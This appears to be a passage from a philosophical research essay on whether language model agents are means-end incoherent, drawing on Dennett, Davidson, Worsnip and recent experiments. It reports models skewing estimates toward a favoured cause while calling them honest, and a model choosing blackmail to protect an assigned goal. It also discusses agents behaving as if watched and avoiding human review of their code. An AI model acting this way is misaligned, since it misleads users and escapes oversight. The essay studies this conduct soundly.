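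*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest results in the other direction. The paper uses "value leakage" for cases in which a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In one experiment, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet, money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side would help the good cause.

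For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the good cause would benefit if the model's estimate fell below 40 million spots. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times, reaching 48 million and then 41 million before answering 36 million. It repeatedly described its estimates as honest. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was more open and wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that supported the good cause.

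In this design the step is necessary, because the good cause gets the money only if the estimate is on the right side of the bet. The model's reasoning shows that it understands this, and its gradual revisions look like a search for a route to a fixed result. We therefore have decent evidence that the model has an end and a means-end belief, but here it takes the means. Its instrumental reasoning works, though it sacrifices the accuracy the user asked for.

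It would be harder to use the same design to show that a model fails to act on an end it has. Betley and colleagues partly infer a model's values from the bias in its answers, so if a model showed no bias, they would have less reason to think it had the end at all. They avoid this problem in another experiment by first asking models which leisure activities they prefer. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to pick between two activities at random, as a tiebreaker for a user who can't decide. Several models picked the activities they had said they preferred more often than expected by chance. However, this preference could be a habit of favouring certain words rather than a settled aim.

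Betley and his co-authors also briefly report an exploratory experiment in which models worked harder to complete a transfer of money when they favoured the recipient. This seems to contradict the finding that models don't write better essays for the outcomes they prefer. One difference is that completing the transfer gives the recipient the money, whereas an essay helps only if it wins a competition and the sponsor then pays. Trying again may also be necessary if the first attempt at a transfer fails, whereas polishing a paragraph is optional. The effect may depend on how directly the work leads to the outcome, but an exploratory experiment isn't enough to establish that.

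In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave some of Anthropic's models even more direct access to what they preferred by letting them move between four virtual rooms and read the letters there. One room held letters on topics the model had said it would like to discuss, while the others held coding problems, repetitive chores, or insults and criticism. The researchers then attached costs and rewards to the rooms to see whether the models would change their behaviour. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably overall, but much more strongly in some models and conditions than in others.

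A model has to go to the room that contains a letter to read it, and the models had toured all four rooms before choosing, so they plausibly believed this. The step from end to means is also very easy. But a model that says it would like to discuss philosophy and then goes into the coding room may have only a weak preference for philosophy, and need not have intended to discuss it.

### Choices that depend on another player

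The gap between rankings and behaviour also appears when models have to trade several things off at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared three models' answers to 15 sets of choice questions with their moves in three games. They described preferences in both settings with one utility function, given here without a constant that only fixes the scale:

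U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

X is the model's own payoff, Y is the other player's and E is the effect on the environment. The model's weights on money, on the gap between the payoffs and on the environment are θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env. The altruism weight, θ_a, is 0 if only the model's own money counts, 0.5 if both players' money counts equally, and 1 if only the other player's money counts.

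In the first game, each token a player contributes to a common project benefits both players but returns less than one token to the contributor. Suppose it returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. A model that contributes ten tokens then loses a net six, and the other player gains eight. Leaving the other terms aside, a model that counts both payoffs equally will contribute, while one that counts only its own will keep the tokens. In the second game, players risk losing much of their money if they together contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust.

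When answering the choice questions, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own money and the other player's. In the games, their altruism weights were close to zero, and they gave the environment less weight than in their answers. Poor planning over several rounds doesn't fully explain the difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers would predict. Estimates from one game predicted choices in the other games fairly well, so the models weren't playing at random.

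The models' moves reflected assigned priorities much more clearly than they did unprompted preferences. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions of what a player should care about, from pure self-interest to exclusive concern for the environment. The priorities they inferred from the games broadly followed these descriptions, but how closely depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game with the risk of loss, but only 0.423 in the game with the shared resource.

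A model that keeps its tokens isn't necessarily neglecting the means to an altruistic end. The prompt explains what each contribution does, so the model plausibly knows how to help the other player, but it may never have intended to. The method used by Abels and his co-authors can attribute a move to short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move or a random lapse, instead of to the model's preferences. But they acknowledge that it doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. A small contribution might indicate that the model cares little about the other player or that it cares and chose badly, and only the second explanation would resemble incoherence at all.

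### When only a harmful step will do

In most of these experiments, the model could reach the outcome without the step it omitted. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) rules this out by giving a model a goal and describing a situation in which it can preserve the goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. This design fits the instrumental principle unusually well, but the experiments used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the figures may not hold for others.

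Jaipersaud and Creager presented the same conflict in several ways. The simplest was a short question with two possible answers. A longer version told a story and let the model respond freely, and the most realistic one spread the facts over a simulated mailbox that the model had to search. They also had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and fitted a scale to each set of comparisons. Together, the scales explained more than half of the variation in the model's answers to short questions left out of the fitting. The model was more likely to choose the harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe.

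When the model chose between the two options in a short answer and then had to use a software tool, its choice also predicted almost perfectly whether it would use the tool to do the harm. This result contrasts sharply with the essay competition, and the difference in the questions probably explains much of the contrast. Choosing whether to blackmail someone in order to keep a goal is close to forming an intention, which settles what to do, whereas choosing between patients of two nationalities ranks outcomes that the model may never try to bring about.

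Jaipersaud and Creager also divide the rate of harmful action into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm or refusal) × P(harm, given harm or refusal)

A model that does the harm in 10 per cent of cases may refuse in the other 90 per cent, or it may refuse in only 10 per cent and leave the conflict unresolved in the remaining 80. In the more realistic settings, the rate of harm was low mostly because the model left the conflict unresolved. The rate fell further as the model had to discover more of the facts for itself.

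On the wide-scope reading, both resolutions can satisfy the instrumental principle, because a model that does the harm has taken the means and one that refuses and accepts the loss has given up the end. Any means-end incoherence would be among the responses that do neither. But some of these models alert a human or look for a harmless alternative, and they may not believe that the harm is necessary, even if the researchers stipulated that it is. Others never found the email describing the conflict. The experiment doesn't sort the unresolved responses finely enough to show whether any came from a means-end incoherent model.

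## Whether a violation shows irrationality or a missing end

The coding agent's missing review is as hard to interpret as the unresolved responses in the experiment on harmful actions. To find out why the agent didn't request one, we need to know what else it did and what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

### Five explanations for one missing review

If the connection was working and Thursday would have been too late, five explanations remain for the missing request. In this case, a software agent is easier to study than a swimmer, because developers who saved its files, notes and conversation can restart it from Wednesday morning many times, change one thing each time, and compare the results.

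| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| It never intended the release | It takes no other steps towards a release, even easy ones with nothing competing for its time |
| It dropped the release | It took steps up to a certain point, then stopped, and now accepts work that rules out a Friday release |
| It didn't believe that it needed the review | It tries to publish without one, or requests one as soon as someone shows it the policy |
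| It gave way to another end | It requests the review if nobody has asked it to tidy the documentation |
| It was means-end incoherent | It keeps preparing the release, turns down work that would delay it and tells others that nothing ships without a review, but doesn't request one |

An agent can be incoherent even when it neglects one end for the sake of another. The agent tidying its documentation is coherent if that work led it to abandon the release, but incoherent if it still intends to ship on Friday. In the second case, the documentation explains the incoherence, much as dread of forms explains the swimmer's lapse.

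To check the means-end belief, developers could use a measure of belief strength that Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose. They consider how a model would answer the question "Is it the case that *p*?", adding up the probabilities of all the replies that affirm *p* and, separately, of all those that deny it. The strength of the belief is then

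affirming / (affirming + denying)

If the coding agent would affirm that the release needs a review with probability 0.6, deny it with probability 0.2 and otherwise change the subject, its belief has a strength of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the measure won't work for models that can lie, because it relies on what the model would answer. An agent might also give the right answer when asked and ignore it while working, so it would be wise to check whether it ever tries to publish without a review.

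### The argument for a missing end

We can't see an agent's ends, so we attribute them to make sense of what it does. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a chess-playing computer. Someone who knows the program could in principle work out its next move from the instructions, which Dennett calls taking the design stance. Against a good program this is hopeless, so a human opponent takes the intentional stance and asks what the best move would be, given the computer's goals and information. Dennett claims only that we can predict the computer's moves by attributing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them.

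The argument that the coding agent lacks the end then runs as follows:

1. We attribute an end to an agent because the end helps to explain and predict what the agent does.
2. An end does this by leading the agent to take steps that it believes the end requires.
3. If the agent never takes such steps, the end explains and predicts nothing.
4. So we have no grounds for attributing it.

If the agent tidies documentation in every run and does nothing about the release, we have no reason to say that it intends to ship.

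Donald Davidson went further than Dennett, arguing in the essays in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that anything with a mind must be largely rational, because a belief or desire has its content only through its place among many others that fit together. He also argues that ends may be *represented* in a computer without entitling us to say that the computer *has* them. The words "ship the release by Friday" in the agent's instructions would be an example of a represented end. Davidson thought that typed answers alone could never show that a computer means anything, because an interpreter also has to observe how it interacts with the world they share. A coding agent that edits files and responds to failed tests gives an interpreter more evidence than typed answers do, though perhaps less than Davidson wanted.

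The conclusion, step 4, concerns our grounds for attributing an end. To infer that the agent doesn't have the end, we must add that having an end consists in being best understood as having it. People who think of intentions as inner states will reject this, since such a state might exist without having any effect. But they would still need evidence that the state exists, which is hard to get for a language model.

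The argument can also prove too much. Dennett observes that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that he didn't hear, didn't know, or cared more about something else, and only then question his rationality. If he remains unpredictable, we may stop treating him as rational and rely on the patterns we have noticed in his responses. This order is sensible, but an interpreter who never got past the first stage could explain away any lapse by adjusting what the agent believed or wanted. Like the swimmer's friends, she would then be unable to count anyone as breaking the principle.

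### Lapses against a background of success

The argument applies to an agent that *never* takes steps towards its supposed end. Suppose instead that the coding agent has written the release notes, repaired two failing tests and turned down a task that would have taken until Saturday. We can't explain these actions if we say that it never intended the release. A better explanation is that it intends the release but has failed to do something the release requires.

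Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, distinguishes the irrational from the nonrational. He calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", so only a mostly rational agent can be irrational. He also explains why such failures are hard to identify. The better we explain a lapse by the agent's other beliefs and aims, the more it looks like a reasonable choice. But if we call an agent incoherent too readily, we lose the background of rationality that let us attribute attitudes to it.

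*Rationality and Charity* (1983) argues that Davidson and Dennett are still too reluctant to find people irrational. Psychologists and economists can have good reasons to interpret their subjects' behaviour as irrational, and it may even be right to translate what someone says as contradictory or absurd. On this view, charity is a presumption that evidence can overturn. That seems right for the coding agent, since each way of excusing it raises a difficulty. If we suppose it had given up on the release, we have to explain why it was still writing release notes an hour later.

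No exact amount of background success separates a lapse from a missing end. Suppose a release has ten necessary steps and the agent knows them all. If it takes nine, it has probably lapsed, and if it takes none, it probably lacks the end.

Which steps the agent omits and how difficult the others are also matter. If the agent omits a different step each time, the omissions look like lapses. If on every release it does everything except request reviews, it may have a different end, such as shipping without anyone examining its code. Developers could test this by offering it an automated check that no human reads and seeing whether it avoids that too. An agent that takes only the steps it would have taken anyway while tidying files gives little evidence of an end. One that spends hours on a failing test and then omits a one-line request looks much more like the swimmer who arranged her lift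 and left the form blank.

Some of the experimental results are easier to classify on this basis. Models that wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly showed no sign of pursuing those outcomes in their writing, so a missing end is the simpler explanation. The model that measured its blocks too few times was building the towers, so its omission looks more like a lapse in rationality, although the extra measurements weren't strictly necessary.

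### What happens when the agent notices

We can also look at what the agent does once it sees the conflict. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* proposes that attitudes are jointly incoherent if and only if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency". Under full transparency, the person knows and consciously believes that she has them all, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate parts of her mind. Worsnip counts the lack of an intention as one of these attitudes, so a person can also resolve the conflict by forming the missing intention.

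In Worsnip's example, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to be the one who tells her. You also know that you can do this only by calling her today. You find the prospect so awkward that you never put the two thoughts together, so you never form the intention to call. This is a familiar kind of failure. But suppose you announce that you absolutely intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you have no intention of calling. That sounds like a joke. Worsnip thinks that if you could sincerely keep this up, you would only wish to tell her, not really intend to.

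Worsnip thinks that when someone seems means-end incoherent, either she hasn't fully noticed her attitudes or one of them is weaker than an intention or a belief. We can't tell which from her own description, because any informative theory of intention implies that people sometimes misdescribe what they intend.

This also gives us a more modest form of charity. If Tim intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge, we infer that he thinks there is beer in the fridge, not that he thinks the only beer is in the garage. Worsnip points out that this assumes only that Tim's attitudes fit together. We can make the inference even if Tim has no good evidence that any beer is left, or if he ought to be at a child support hearing instead.

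In Brunero's account, the swimmer stays incoherent even after other people point out the problem. This conflicts with Worsnip's strict view, on which she doesn't intend to race if she fully takes in the problem and still changes nothing. Worsnip also describes a milder view, which he prefers for people who knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. On that view, they must have some disposition to revise their attitudes, but something can block it. He is inclined to be stricter about means and ends, though he counts the milder view as a version of his own. The milder view seems better here, because the swimmer's dread could block the disposition. We then needn't say that she stopped intending to race when a friend mentioned the form, even though her alarm was still set for five.

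Fink objects that the disposition isn't enough for incoherence. Someone may want to go skiing and have no belief about whether she wants to. This isn't irrational, yet once she becomes fully aware of the desire, she will believe that she has it. Fink's wider complaint, in *What (in)coherence is not*, is that Worsnip's account implies that a person is incoherent just for having a single attitude. Worsnip has since made the more modest claim that all and only incoherent states share the disposition, so we can use it as a test. Fink's example is a problem for the test too, because people can change their attitudes on noticing them even when nothing was wrong.

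### Running the test on a model

Developers could apply Worsnip's test to the coding agent as follows:

1. Restart many copies of the agent from the state they saved on Wednesday.
2. Show some copies the agent's message about the release beside the log of what it has done since. Ask each to list its current plans, what they require, and what it has decided to do, without suggesting that anything is wrong.
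3. Show other copies the same message beside an *optional* step that the agent skipped, such as adding screenshots to the release notes, and ask the same questions.
4. Let every copy continue without reminders, and record what it does as well as what it writes.

The third step deals with cases like Fink's skier by showing how often the agent changes its plans merely because someone has made it take stock. Some copies see that the review is missing, and others see that the screenshots are missing. If the first group requests the review or cancels the release far more often than the second group adds the screenshots or cancels the release, the agent probably has the disposition that Worsnip describes. If the first group replies that small releases don't need a review, the agent may never have had the means-end belief. If copy after copy in the first group acknowledges the problem and goes back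 to the documentation, either something is blocking the disposition or the agent never intended the release.

A model may revise its plans merely to please users. People like it when an assistant fixes an omission they mention, and their rankings help shape the model. An agent that never intended the release might therefore request the review as soon as a user asked about it. The comparison with screenshots helps, since an agent that fixes whatever a user mentions will add screenshots too. But an agent might request only the review because it has learned that users care more about reviews than about screenshots.

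Developers could therefore change what would please the user. Suppose the user remarks that review requests are a nuisance and that the documentation matters more. If the agent still requests the review, it isn't simply doing what the user would like, but a failure to request it is hard to interpret, because the remark may have given the agent a good reason to drop the release. It might be better to leave the user out and let the agent find its own message in a log it has to read for another purpose. Even then, training may have taught it to behave as if someone were watching. An agent that revises its plans only when this would please someone may have had approval as its end all along.

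It is also doubtful whether an agent that reads its own message meets Worsnip's condition. The agent has to know that it now has the intention, and a sentence in a log doesn't establish that. A person can read in an old diary that she intends to move to Lisbon when she no longer does. Worsnip also requires a conscious belief, and nobody knows whether a language model can have one. Developers can test only whether the agent has access to information about its plans and omissions, and whether that information changes what it does.

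### One subject at one time

Attitudes are means-end incoherent only if the same subject holds them at the same time. We know who the subject is in the swimmer's case, but the coding agent's attitudes could belong to the trained network, a character that the network plays, or the agent that exists within a single conversation.

A result about the network's preferences shows why the choice matters. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that produces text by predicting the next word is bound to be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the answers that fit the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to those that fit B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Someone asks it to choose between a different pair of options in each of three separate conversations, and it always gives the more likely answer. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each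 of these answers has a probability of 0.6. Each ranking is coherent, but the model's choices form a cycle, so a trader could keep charging it a small fee for each swap indefinitely. Goldstein shows that a model can also accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect the meanings of sentences and are spread over enough different rankings. Goldstein expects the second assumption to hold however large models become, because a good predictor of text remains uncertain about what comes next. But a model can be uncertain about most words and nearly certain which of two outcomes to choose. In the preference experiments, the largest models' choices very rarely formed a cycle. Goldstein accepts that research is needed to find out how often such failures occur, and that people with some intransitive preferences can still have beliefs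 and desires. Falling short of *ideal* rationality therefore doesn't show that a model has no ends.

Goldstein's argument concerns beliefs and preferences, but we can extend it to intentions. Suppose that the network gives some probability to each of three points of view:

| Point of view | Probability | Intends the release | Believes it needs the review | Intends the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
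| Careful | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hasty | 0.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Uninterested | 0.35 | No | Yes | No |
| Likelier answer | | Yes (0.65) | Yes (0.65) | No (0.70) |

In three separate conversations, the network would answer that it intends the release, that the release requires the review, and that it doesn't intend the review. Together these answers are means-end incoherent, though none of the three points of view is incoherent by itself. This evidence doesn't show that the network is irrational, because its answers are like the results of three votes in a committee whose members have different plans.

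The result changes if someone asks all three questions in one conversation. Once the model has answered yes to the first two, only the careful point of view fits its answers, so a good predictor will answer yes to the third. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts only as long as a conversation. Goldstein traces a similar idea to Shanahan and colleagues, who regard a model as a device that plays different characters in response to different prompts.

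One conversation can contain more than one character. Suppose the software tells the model to write as a project manager in the morning and as a programmer in the afternoon. The manager announces the release, and the programmer tidies the documentation. If the instrumental principle applies to the characters, they may be no more incoherent than two colleagues who haven't agreed on a plan.

For the coding agent as described so far, the conversation is the most plausible subject, because the agent posted its message and neglected the review within the same piece of work. Its plan was in the text it was reading each time it chose what to do next, so Goldstein's result about separate conversations doesn't excuse the neglect.

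According to Davidson, irrationality is possible because a single mind contains several partly independent groups of beliefs, desires and memories. Someone can therefore hold contradictory beliefs as long as they stay apart. Worsnip's test suggests that a divided mind differs from two minds because its parts can come together, and when they do, the person is disposed to revise something. Two conversations that share no notes never come together, so by this test they count as two minds. The test is incomplete, since two colleagues who compare notes will also revise their plans. But a colleague can coherently keep her own plan after hearing yours, whereas you can't coherently treat your own plan as somebody else's.

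### Irrational, or outside rationality altogether

So far we have assumed that the coding agent has attitudes that the norms of rationality apply to. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*, where those norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational.

On one view, models that have only learned to predict text are arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to them. A belief is defective if it is false, but nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. The internal states of a purely predictive model serve to predict text that itself contains contradictions, and a false representation isn't defective if it helps with this. So even if these states represent the world, they aren't beliefs, and a conflict between them doesn't violate a norm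 of rationality.

Hofweber and colleagues think a model's internal states can acquire the function of being true, and so can be beliefs, if developers have trained the model further to be truthful, trained it on text selected for its truth, or connected it to the world through something like perception. They think such a model ought to have consistent beliefs at any given time, even if developers put one of those beliefs there by editing the network directly.

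Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions for later, but we can infer how a parallel argument would go. A purely predictive model would have no intentions, whereas rewards for completing tasks could give a model's plans the function of getting things done, and the instrumental principle might then apply. The plans' specific function would depend on the rewards. If developers rewarded the coding agent only for passing automated tests, its plans might have the function of passing tests but not of getting a human review.

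Training on a mix of consistent and contradictory text makes a model's failures hard to diagnose. If the model gives contradictory answers, it may have failed to be consistent, or it may have accurately learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues therefore recommend training models on artificial text whose consistency researchers can control. They report that in a related experiment with such text, a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent the text was. The same problem should arise for plans, because people often write that they will do something and then don't. A coding agent that announces a release and neglects the review may be imitating this pattern. To test this, researchers could train a model on text in which people always either carry out their plans or withdraw them, and see whether the omissions stop.

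Goldstein gives a further reason to doubt that models' failures are irrational. When people depart from what their beliefs and desires recommend, we can usually explain this by adding some noise or a known bias. When a language model does so, a better explanation is that it followed its probabilities for the next word. But that explanation also covers the model's successes. If it showed that the agent had no end when it skipped the review, it would also show that the agent had none when it repaired the tests. Dennett's chess player can admit that the computer is only following its program and still do better by thinking about what the computer is trying to achieve.

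Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare our puzzlement at language models with that of social scientists studying strange behaviour in other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed, partly because these help us see when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. A pragmatic investigator of the coding agent would try several kinds of explanation for its lapse and keep whichever helped most.

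For example, the conversation may contain so many documentation edits that another edit has become the most likely continuation. Developers could replace the old edits with unrelated text of the same length, leaving the plan, the review policy and the documentation task in place. If the agent then requests the review, repetition probably caused the omission. The agent could still have had the end, just as Bratman's cyclist may ride past the bookshop on autopilot while still intending to stop there. It would help to see whether the agent publishes the release after the review comes back or finds something else to tidy.
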